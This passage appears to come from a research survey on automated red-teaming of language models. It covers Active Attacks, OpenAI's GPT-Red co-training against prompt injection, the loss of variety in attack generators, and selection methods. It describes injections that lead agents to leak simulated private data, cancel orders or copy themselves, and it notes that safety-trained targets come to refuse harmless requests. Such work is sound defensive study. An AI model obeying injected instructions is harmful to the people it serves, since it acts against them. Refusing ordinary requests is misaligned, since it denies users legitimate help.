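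The paper describes five rounds in its main text and four in its appendix. Both can be right, because 5,000 steps allow five generators with four rounds of safety training between them. Prompt variety rose with each round and levelled off after the fifth.

Active learning inspired Active Attacks, but the method doesn't compute an uncertainty score. The loop tests every prompt the generator writes and selects only by the threshold for entering the pool, which favours prompts that worked.

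Retraining the target adds little training time. Generator training took 22 hours and 34 minutes, and the periodic safety training added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 5.76%. Safety training is quick because the target only has to copy refusals, whereas training the generator requires new replies and scores throughout.

### How much safer were the targets?

Yun and colleagues report a defence rate, the share of attacks that a target resists. They trained copies of each target on the attacks from six methods, then tested every copy against all six. The table averages the defence rates over the four targets, with three runs for each. It leaves out the separate results for two methods that learned only from example prompts, because even targets without this training resisted about 98% of their attacks.

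| Target's training attacks (defence rate, %) | Tested on REINFORCE | PPO with novelty | GFlowNet | Active Attacks | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.85 | 18.48 | 3.45 | 11.25 | 39.59 |
| REINFORCE | 99.98 | 82.96 | 62.85 | 45.04 | 81.48 |
| PPO with novelty | 86.56 | 100.00 | 60.83 | 51.47 | 82.86 |
| GFlowNet | 93.39 | 83.56 | 97.89 | 71.86 | 91.00 |
| Active Attacks | 100.00 | 99.28 | 99.76 | 99.56 | 99.71 |

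REINFORCE is a basic form of reinforcement learning, and "PPO with novelty" adds a reward for prompts unlike earlier ones. GFlowNet trains the generator to write prompts with probability proportional to their reward, and Active Attacks uses the same training but changes the target during it. All four methods had the same number of reward queries.

The average defence rate rises from 91.00% with GFlowNet to 99.71% with Active Attacks. These averages include each method's own attacks, which gives each method an advantage. The REINFORCE and PPO attacks allow a fairer comparison because they came from neither method, and on those alone the defence rate is still higher with Active Attacks (99.6%) than with GFlowNet (88.5%).

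Part of that gap comes from a few very bad runs. Against PPO attacks, the Gemma target trained on GFlowNet attacks scored 66.67% with a standard deviation of 47.14, which is what two runs at 100% and one at 0% would give. GFlowNet data often protected the target completely and occasionally not at all, while the results for Active Attacks varied much less.

The two methods rank in the opposite order by attack success rate on the untrained targets, where GFlowNet attacks succeeded 96.55% of the time and Active Attacks 88.75%. A generator that repeats the easiest attack can score well, but the target learns less from its prompts.

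Yun and colleagues also used the 1,024 prompts found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen target to train nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The trained models had defence rates between 97.5% and 99.4%. Training on the GFlowNet prompts instead gave lower rates for eight of the nine. For Llama-3.3-70B the rate was 70.5%, slightly below the 71.8% from training on the prompts of a generator that had been given only a few examples. The test attacks also came from generators trained against the small Qwen target, so the results show that the large models learned to resist those attacks. A generator trained against the 70-billion-parameter model might find others.

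The same gap affects the headline figure of 99.71%. No generator was trained against the final target, so nobody knows how quickly a new one would learn to attack it successfully. This could matter a lot, since the last SEAS target failed about three times as often against the third-round generator as against the second-round one.

Yun and colleagues also changed the generator and the judge, with less clear results. A 3-billion-parameter Llama generator raised the success rate from 87.35% to 96.84%, but its prompts were more alike. With a different judge, the success rate and standard deviation were the same as in the original setup, 87.35% and 0.15. An exact match between two separate experiments is unlikely, so one entry may be a copying error.

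### The 400-fold gain

Yun and colleagues write in their abstract that Active Attacks improved "cross-attack success rates" against GFlowNet from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times, and they repeat the claim in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The full results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct show that the two numbers come from different generators attacking different targets, so they don't measure an increase in a single attack success rate.

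| Attack success rate (%) | Untrained target | Target trained on GFlowNet attacks | Target trained on Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet generator | 90.66 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Active Attacks generator | 77.38 | 31.28 | 0.81 |

Active Attacks prompts succeeded against the GFlowNet-trained target 31.28% of the time, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded against the Active Attacks-trained target 0.07% of the time, a ratio of about 447. That ratio combines two advantages of Active Attacks. Its generator finds attacks the GFlowNet-trained target hasn't seen, and its target resists the attacks the GFlowNet generator finds.

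The denominator is also very small. If each run tested 1,024 prompts, as many as the team collected for training, 0.07% is about two successes across all three runs, and a third success would have cut the ratio to about 320. The same ratio is 120 for the Mistral target and 40 for Gemma, and it is undefined for Llama because the denominator is zero.

The 31.28% is more informative by itself, though its standard deviation is 25.52 over three runs. Similar shares of Active Attacks prompts (24% to 31%) succeeded against the other GFlowNet-trained targets. GFlowNet training therefore seems not to protect against about a quarter or more of the prompts Active Attacks finds.

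### Did the targets refuse harmless requests?

A target that refuses everything would have a defence rate of 100%, so it is important to also measure how often the target refuses harmless requests. Yun and colleagues don't report this. They tested the retrained Qwen model on six general benchmarks covering science, common sense and school mathematics, and the scores barely changed or rose slightly. But most of these benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can do well on them and still refuse ordinary questions.

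Some of the successful "attacks" look harmless. One is a plain question about treating tetanus, which the judge classed as specialised advice, and another is about keeping other people off one's own network. Once such a prompt enters the pool, the target learns to refuse it. Refusals of harmless requests doubled in Wang and colleagues' Mistral target, and something similar may have happened here.

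### Many targets at once

OpenAI has built a much larger co-training loop. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack generator that started as GPT-5.5 and learned by attacking a varied set of OpenAI's models while those models were being trained to resist it. Training the generator took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning used for a recent GPT-5 model.

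GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections. In a direct injection, a user tries to override the developer's instructions, as when a customer tries to get the shop's code. An indirect injection is placed in material the model reads while it works, such as an email, web page or file. To keep the attacks realistic, OpenAI let GPT-Red change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files in each task.

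Each round has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, a target and a place where GPT-Red may write.
2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the target to send out simulated private data, and shows it part of what the target will see.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, studies the result and revises. It then submits one final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn nothing.
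5. The program inserts the final attack, and the target continues its task.
6. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack reaches its goal. The target earns reward for resisting and completing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

An important difference from Active Attacks is that the target is rewarded for completing its task, so giving up whenever an email looks suspicious is a poor strategy. On the smaller set of tasks about harmful requests, the target can still do well by refusing.

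After each trial in step 3, GPT-Red may see everything the target did, and often the probabilities of the target's words. To find out how much trial and error helps, Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries. It succeeded more often when it could revise after each result than when it used the queries for independent attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

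This somewhat resembles active learning, though GPT-Red uses no explicit selection rule or uncertainty score. In one example, it found a secret four-digit number by repeatedly dividing up the remaining possibilities, much as Settles's learner searches for a threshold on a line.

### Does training the attacker help?

Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers for training a smaller GPT-5 model to resist direct injections. The first was a fixed model with written instructions, the second was a fixed model that could also test its attacks on the target, and the third was trained alongside the target. Co-training produced the fastest improvement and the most robust target on held-out tests. The paper plots these results in a chart but doesn't give the values in the text.

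That comparison doesn't separate the effect of training the attacker from the effect of retraining the target it learns on. Another experiment comes closer by training only the attacker. The attacker became good at attacking its own target but did worse against others, and was more likely to repeat one strategy. The paper reports this result in two sentences and shows no data.

During co-training, the attack success rate rose when the attacker found a strategy and fell when the target learned to resist it. The attacker then moved on to another strategy. Simple attacks tended to come early and more complex ones later. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better against every version of the target, including the old ones, so in this experiment the attacker kept its earlier skills while learning new ones.

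### GPT-Red against human testers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers using an internal copy of the scenarios from a public 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the post that announced the system, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

Only part of that difference comes from training. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could test attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't produce. This test fixed the scenarios in advance, so it couldn't measure that ability.

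GPT-Red also worked against a live vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it reached all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, it did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks and made more progress on the hard ones.

MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that use images or take several turns of conversation. People still find attacks that it misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it one of these and asks for variations. Wallace and colleagues say that it has had less training on images, longer conversations and requests for harmful content.

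### What still gets through GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it highlights, fails six times less often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark than its best model from four months earlier. The share of attacks that still succeed depends heavily on which attacks the test uses:

- GPT-Red's direct injections succeed 0.05% of the time, according to OpenAI.
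- Indirect injections in the copied competition scenarios succeed less than 4% of the time, as Wallace and colleagues report. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the figure at about 3.8%.
- One family of direct injections, found by an earlier version of GPT-Red, succeeds 4.1% of the time, down from 94.8% against GPT-5.1.
- Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeed just under 23% of the time, down from over 90% against GPT-5, in figures that OpenAI gave MIT Technology Review.
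- On a set of attacks, datasets and tasks that the team kept out of training, the success rate ranges from 11% to just under 50%.
- Human attacks from the 2025 competition never succeed, after a person corrected one reply that the judge had misgraded.

The held-out tests are the most demanding, partly because the team ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training. These results are better evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks than the 0.05% figure is, because that figure comes from attacks by the same generator that supplied the training data.

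The Decoder points out that even a low success rate lets many attacks through when there are hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 3.8% chance of success, an attacker has a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 98% chance in a hundred. The risk could be lower in practice because real attempts on one system are unlikely to be independent, and a deployed product has other safeguards that OpenAI left out of the competition test.

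GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the tests on GPT-5.6, but it had not trained against that model. A successor that had might do considerably better. It's also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI doesn't report a version of GPT-5.6 trained without its attacks, and the models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from its predecessors. (The post says this began with GPT-5.3, the paper with GPT-5.2.)

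OpenAI's post says that neither refusals of harmless requests nor the model's general abilities got worse, but the post and the paper's text give no figures for this.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

All the performance figures for GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 above come from OpenAI, including those in the press reports. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests that depend on it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's results look "very promising", but she had not tested the system.

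The outside evidence is better for one of the attacks, because a separate team found a very similar one at about the same time, during a competition to find flaws in an open OpenAI model. This supports the claim that GPT-Red can find real weaknesses, but it doesn't confirm any of the success rates.

Later figures also come from OpenAI, but second-hand. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The second figure comes from a blog's reading of OpenAI's documentation. If these numbers are right, indirect injections remain harder to defend against. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red has also found injections that make agents copy the attack into their own emails and files, though only in simulations.

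Other laboratories have published less that is directly comparable. Wallace and colleagues describe the usual industry method as rewarding a model for resisting attacks that come from human testers, models given written instructions, or real incidents, and cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. They also cite *PISmith* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train attackers against prompt-injection defences, among earlier projects with narrower goals or fewer kinds of task. They consider co-training projects from 2023 and 2025 the closest to their own, and say the main difference is that theirs is much larger.

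### Resetting the generator or adding targets

Active Attacks and GPT-Red both retrain the target to push the generator towards new attacks, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Active Attacks | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's starting point | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-5.5 |
| Training effort | About 24 hours on one graphics card | Comparable to the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model |
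| Number of targets | One per run | Many |
| Target retraining | Every 1,000 steps | Throughout training |
| Generator reset | After each round of target training | None reported |
| Access to the target before submitting | None, each prompt is a single attempt | Repeated trials and revisions |
| Failure sought | Harmful replies to short prompts | Mainly obeying injected instructions |
| What the target learns | To refuse | To resist and finish its task |

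The differences in resets and number of targets may be connected. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a single target, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though the target was also learning. Yun and colleagues also used a single target and got more varied attacks, but they reset the generator after each round. Retraining the target may not be enough by itself to keep attacks varied, though the two projects differ too much in scale and task to be sure.

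Adding targets seems to help even if they aren't retrained. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. For a small team, attacking several fixed open models might be a simpler way to get varied attacks than repeatedly retraining one.

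Yun and colleagues didn't test a reset without retraining the target, or retraining without a reset. Either experiment would take little compute at their scale. If resetting alone produced most of the variety, the shop could leave its bot unchanged during the search, and its results from earlier rounds would stay valid.

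## Should the loop select uncertain attacks or varied ones?

Suppose the shop can send two of three messages. Its surrogate gives a standard deviation of 0.30 for messages A and B and 0.20 for message C, so a rule that picks the most uncertain messages sends A and B. But A and B are paraphrases whose scores have a correlation of 0.95. Once the shop has the result for A, the standard deviation for B falls to $0.30\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.09$. C is unrelated to A, so its standard deviation stays at 0.20, and A and C are the better pair.

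A batch of the highest-scoring messages fills up with near-duplicates because similar messages get similar scores, and the messages are all ranked before any results come back. This happens whether the score measures predicted success or uncertainty. If 250 of the shop's 600 messages are versions of one promising idea, they could take all 200 places in the batch. Sending one message at a time and refitting the surrogate after each would solve the problem, but the shop would have to wait for a reply 200 times. Bayesian Red Teaming instead fills each batch with weakly correlated prompts and penalises repetitive ones.

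### Why reward training narrows the generator

A batch of similar attacks wastes some queries, but the next batch can be more varied. The repetition is harder to correct once the generator has trained on those attacks.

Suppose a loop trains its generator on every successful attack, and the generator copies the mix of its training data exactly. One family of attacks starts at 10% of the output and works 35% of the time, while all other attacks work 21% of the time. Each round multiplies the ratio of that family to the other attacks by 35/21, or about 1.67, so the family makes up 92% of the output after nine rounds. If the success rates are instead 62% and 52%, the family takes 25 rounds to reach 90%.

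Rewarding only success does nothing to stop the loop from repeating an attack, since the thousandth copy earns the same reward as the first. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that most reinforcement learning methods concentrate on the outputs with the highest reward and often end up with a single prompt.

### Measuring diversity reduction

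Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues reported earlier in 2026 that an attack generator produced less varied attacks when it trained by group-relative policy optimization against a target that was also training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce this result with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the generator and Phi-4-mini-instruct as the target. A HarmBench classifier judged the target's replies, and the reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one.

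Tava did three runs of 12 rounds each. In each round, the generator updated twice and the target trained once. Before each of its updates, the generator wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, so the three runs produced 110,592 attacks.

To measure variety, Tava had the generator write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the attacks for request $b$ after update $u$. Attack diversity retention is then

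$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacks for a request are as spread out as they were before training. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives a value of 0.60.

Before starting, Tava decided to count a run as narrowed if its attacks still worked and the whole 95% interval for their variety was below 0.75 times the starting level. No run met this standard after four or eight rounds, but all three did after 12, with values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. By then, the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded against the original target had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before it fell.

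Some of the loss comes from attack length. The attacks grew longer in every run, up to twice as long, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. Among attacks of similar length, the values are 0.68 to 0.72, with intervals that stay below 1 but extend above 0.75. Tava also chose the stopping point after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold, so the final figures may look more decisive than they are.

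The measure also can't show which kinds of attack have disappeared. Two runs had almost the same diversity retention (0.64 and 0.62), but one strategy family accounted for 79% of the successes by the end of the first, while four families accounted for between 17% and 32% each in the second. A tester would therefore need to look at the strategies as well as the average distance.

### Which part of the loop causes it?

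In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause with three new runs of 24 generator updates. One repeated the original setup, one kept the target fixed, and one halved the generator's learning rate. All success rates in the table are against the original target.

| | Retrained target | Fixed target | Retrained target, half learning rate |
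|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success rate after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The generator's attacks lost variety sooner with a fixed target than with a retrained one, but by the end variety had fallen to about the same level in both cases. Retraining the target therefore seems to delay the loss of variety without preventing it. Halving the learning rate also delayed the loss, partly because the generator learned everything more slowly. When Tava compared the runs at success rates between 40% and 60%, the slower generator's attacks were less varied than those from the original setup.

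Each setup had only one run, and runs can differ a lot by chance. The first two setups used identical settings until the target's first update, yet their diversity retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. The difference between them after 12 updates is still probably more than chance, because the fixed-target result is then three standard deviations below the average of four runs with a retrained target.

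Tava tested six possible causes, using these runs and the records of the earlier three.

| Possible cause | What Tava found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the target removes attacks that used to work | The generator narrowed sooner with a fixed target | Not required for narrowing |
| Some attacks work better than others, whatever the training | Attacks most like an earlier success worked 10 to 15 points more often than others in every run | Present, but the source is unknown |
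| The reward for success reinforces those attacks | Successful attacks were less varied than all attacks in 72 of 72 updates | Fits the records, but the causal link is untested |
| Each update uses at most 512 training examples | The chosen examples were about as varied as the full set | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the generator into a corner | The generator lost 30% of its variety even with small updates | Ruled out as the main cause |
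| The measure itself is misleading | Adjusting for length raised the final values by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the fall |

The most likely explanation combines the second and third rows of the table. Some attacks have an advantage, and the reward amplifies it. The rates in the calculation above come from the retrained-target run. Attacks with the most common opening words had a rate of 35%, against 21% for all other attacks, and later 62% against 52%. By the end, 83% to 88% of the generator's attacks began the same way.

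Group-relative training can discourage attacks that work more than half the time. Suppose 85% of the attacks in a group use the common opening and succeed 62% of the time, while the others succeed 52% of the time. The group's average is 0.605 and its standard deviation is 0.489, so the others get an average advantage of $(0.52 - 0.605)/0.489 \approx -0.17$. Tava measured average advantages between −0.12 and −0.18 for the other attacks as the common opening took over. The generator learned to avoid attacks that a tester would still want to know about because the common opening worked slightly better.

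The 512 training examples in the fourth row were a random sample of the attacks with a non-zero advantage, so random selection doesn't preserve variety when the reward favours one kind of attack.

These results don't contradict Active Attacks, which resets its generator after each round of target training. Tava's generator kept its weights throughout, and each target update took only about 12 optimisation steps. More thorough retraining might preserve more variety.

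### Do more attacks make a better defence?

A narrow set of attacks can also be poor training data for the target. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against three attacks neither had seen.

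| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result for the retrained model | 47.5% of tasks hijacked | 27.5% of tasks hijacked |

The model trained on more attacks was easier to hijack, and the same happened in three of the four setups the researchers tried. The test had only 40 tasks, and simple attacks had already broken the original model on all of them. The model trained on more attacks was hijacked on 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of that eight-task difference would be about four tasks, so this single comparison is only suggestive.

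The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. After finding a trick that worked, a tool tended to reuse it across tasks. But by the researchers' own measure, both collections stopped gaining much coverage early in training, and the tools also differ in other ways. PISmith's attacks also covered twice as many tasks, so if variety explains the result, variety of technique must matter more than variety of task.

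Both tools already had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check with trivial edits. Tava found that a measure based on shared three-word phrases barely changed during training, while the average distance between embeddings fell by up to half. Bayesian Red Teaming's repetition penalty also uses word overlap, so it may miss the same kind of repetition.

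The PIPETTE system sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the generator extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the target to check that each action serves the user's request. Standard injection attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the resulting models, but attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. The action check may account for much of these results, so they don't show how much varied attacks help on their own.

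### Sampling in proportion to reward

Active Attacks trains its generator as a GFlowNet, short for generative flow network. Since such a generator writes prompts in proportion to their reward, one with half the reward should appear half as often, instead of disappearing. Lee, Kim and colleagues define the reward of prompt $x$ as

$$R(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log q(x,y)\big]\right) p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

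Here $q(x,y)$ is the judge's probability that reply $y$ is harmful, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the starting model's probability of writing $x$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The second factor favours natural-sounding prompts. If $p(x)$ is the generator's current probability of writing $x$, training minimises

$$\left(\log \frac{Z\,p(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $Z$ is a constant that the program also learns. The loss is zero when $p(x) = R(x)/Z$. If the generator writes a prompt too often for its reward, training makes that prompt less likely, even if it always works.

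In theory, GFlowNet training is close to reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, since the ideal generator for that objective also spreads its output according to reward. In practice, GFlowNet training can use stored attempts from earlier in the run, whereas basic reinforcement learning uses only the generator's current output, so once the generator stops producing a kind of attack, training gets no more evidence that the attack works.

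The variety of proportional sampling depends on $\beta$, which controls how much the best prompts dominate. If the judge scores two equally natural prompts at 0.9 and 0.4, the generator should write the first 2.25 times as often as the second when $\beta = 1$, and about 3,300 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that changing $\beta$ usually increased success but reduced variety, or the reverse.

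They therefore added a final stage, similar to the one Active Attacks later used, that trains the original generator to imitate every prompt that scored above set thresholds during the search. Like MART, this stage trains on every success, but it does so only once, after a long search. MART trains every round, so each round's successes shape the next round's search.

The table shows how generators trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, performed against ten other models.

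| Method | Success rate on Gemma-2b-it | Average success rate on ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Example attacks in the instructions, no training | 18.3% | 16.7% |
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 9.1% |
| PPO with novelty | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 49.7% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on the original target, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked 91% of the time on one other model and never on the remaining nine. PPO with novelty was explicitly rewarded for new prompts but found none that worked, so variety alone is not enough either.

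GFlowNet training alone did worse than showing a model some example attacks. Most of the success came from the imitation stage, which took about two hours after nearly 42 hours of GFlowNet training in a run against Llama 2. The search still mattered because it supplied the successful prompts to imitate. In an experiment on Llama 2, GFlowNet found 9,021 of these prompts, while PPO with novelty found none. However, a method that found no successful prompts is a weak baseline, and all the target models are from 2024 or earlier.

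### Rewarding attacks that fill a grid

Another approach lists the kinds of attack in advance and rewards the generator for covering them. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a 120-cell grid of 12 risk categories by 10 attack styles. It alternates between training the generator and the target, and stores successful attacks in an archive.

Let $H$ be the entropy of the archive's spread over the grid, which is highest when every cell holds the same number of attacks. If adding an attack $x$ changes the entropy by $\Delta H(x)$, its coverage reward is essentially

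$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta H(x)}{\max_b \Delta H(b)}\right),$$

where the denominator is the largest gain that one attack in any cell $b$ could produce. Without this division, the reward would shrink towards zero as the archive grew.

Suppose a grid has four cells that hold 90, 5, 5 and 0 attacks. A new attack earns a bonus of 1.0 in the empty cell, 0.48 in a cell with five attacks, and nothing in the cell with 90. DACE adds the full bonus to the generator's other rewards if the attack works and half if it fails, so the generator is still rewarded for trying a neglected cell where it hasn't yet succeeded.

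The grid removes the reward for trivial rewording, but the generator labels its own attacks, so it could still earn coverage rewards by repeating one trick under different cell labels. Yu and colleagues try to limit this by training the generator on labelled examples first and auditing its labels afterwards.

During the last 15 training steps, DACE's generator used 88% of the cells, while the generator in MAGIC, an earlier co-training method, used 46%. These percentages overstate the difference in variety because DACE's generator still concentrated on some cells. Its entropy was 3.457, equivalent to an even spread over about 32 cells, compared with 3.382, or about 29 cells, for MAGIC's generator. DACE's archive was much more even, at the equivalent of 74 cells.

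The results on other models are stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues tested both generators on 600 harmful requests against four models that neither had trained against. MAGIC's average success rate fell from 44% halfway through training to 14% at the end, below the 33% of an untrained generator. DACE's rose from 63% to 68%. DACE's targets also resisted attacks better than MAGIC's in all 18 comparisons on HarmBench, although they took MAGIC's HarmBench figures from its own paper rather than rerunning it.

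DACE also uses model uncertainty, but to choose which old attacks to train the target on. For each stored attack, it counts $s$ successes and $f$ failures against the target and represents the chance of success by a Beta$(1+s, 1+f)$ distribution. An attack with one success and no failures has an expected success rate of two-thirds, and so does one with 19 successes and nine failures. Thompson sampling draws a rate above 0.8 about 36% of the time for the first attack and about 5% of the time for the second, so the loop keeps retesting attacks with few results. DACE shrinks the counts by a tenth each round because old results are less informative about a target that has since changed.

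These headline results come from the whole system, so they don't separate the effect of the coverage reward from that of the replay method.

### Clustering before selecting

A loop can also select for variety by grouping the candidates by similarity and taking the few most uncertain ones from each group. *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) compared this method with other selection rules, using equal resources for each. The task was to train a text classifier to recognise posts about subjects such as self-harm, emergencies or legal advice.

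The experiment began with 150 labelled Reddit posts and a pool of about 11,000 unlabelled ones. It compared four rules for choosing which posts a person would label next: random choice, highest entropy, a "coreset" rule that picks posts to represent the whole pool, and highest entropy within each cluster. Each rule chose 100 posts, 20 at a time. GPT-3.5 then wrote five variations of each post, which brought the training set for each rule to 750 examples in total. One classifier supplied the uncertainty scores, and the team trained four others on the same data. The table shows F1 scores.

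| Classifier | Random | Most uncertain | Representative | Most uncertain in each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT cased (supplied the scores) | 63.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 | 66.3 |
| BERT uncased | 66.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa | 67.2 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| DistilBERT cased | 57.5 | 63.9 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| DistilBERT uncased | 65.4 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| Average | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 67.7 |
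| Average without the written variations | 52.0 | 53.6 | 50.5 | 55.8 |

Selecting by uncertainty within clusters has the best average, both with and without the written variations. Uncertainty alone beats random choice by only about 1.5 points on average, and it does worse than random for two of the five classifiers in each setting. One of these is the classifier that supplied the scores, which should have benefited most. With the written variations, DistilBERT cased accounts for nearly all of the average gain over random.

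Coverage alone wasn't reliable either. The representative rule did slightly better than uncertainty when GPT-3.5 supplied variations and worse than random when it didn't.

Hassan and colleagues emphasise that clustering found more examples of rare classes. Clustering produced a training set with 30 examples about emergencies, compared with 12 for random choice and none for the representative rule. But each chosen post became six examples, so clustering found five emergency posts and random choice found two. Each rule also produced only one set of 100 posts, and the rules might have ranked differently with other sets.

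Settles's survey also describes both gains and losses against random choice, so the mixed result here isn't unusual.

### How many examples does each kind need?

How much the loop should favour variety depends on whether learning about one kind of example helps with the others. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured this for activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The probes learned to recognise high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instructions. Checkervarty trained them on 10 to 590 conversations written by four language models, then tested them on 14 collections, each containing a different kind of conversation.

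Checkervarty summarises each learning curve by its half-gain size, the number of examples needed for half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions. To find out why the medians differed, Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation at a time and on mixtures of all kinds.

| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Following instructions |
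|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size when training and testing on the same kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Examples needed from a mixture for each example of the right kind | about 1 | about 2 | about 5 |
| Score on other kinds after training on one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Any single kind of example was about equally easy to learn. Following instructions needed far more data than the other two tasks, mainly because examples of one kind helped little with the others. This lack of transfer accounted for 79% of the gap in data needed, measured on a log scale, or 66% when Checkervarty repeated the test with real conversations.

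"Difficulty" in the paper's title means how many examples a probe needs to learn one kind of conversation, not how hard an attack is to find. The main experiment doesn't compare uncertain, random and hardest-first selection, so it can't show which is best. In a smaller but more relevant experiment, language models wrote attacks on the probes for ten rounds, and the probes then trained on the results. The probes improved, especially at recognising whether a reply followed instructions, but none outperformed the best probe trained on plainly prompted conversations. This is mild evidence against concentrating on difficult cases, though the comparison used the best plain set rather than one of equal size.

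The numbers probably don't carry over to an attack generator, because a probe learns to sort conversations into two fixed classes, while a generator has to write attacks that work against a target that may change. The test for overlap between kinds does carry over. The shop could train its generator on messages that exploit one weakness and check whether it gets better at exploiting others. If it does, the shop can safely concentrate its queries. Otherwise, it needs successful attacks of every kind.

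The comparison is closer for the target, which also learns to recognise a class of inputs, namely those it should refuse. Overlap between attacks seems limited, since many Active Attacks prompts still worked on targets trained on GFlowNet attacks.

### Does uncertainty beat the alternatives?

The experiments on APRT, Bayesian Red Teaming and adaptive instruction composition each test only part of this question for attack generators. None compares all four of uncertainty-based, random, hardest-first and coverage-based selection with the same number of queries.

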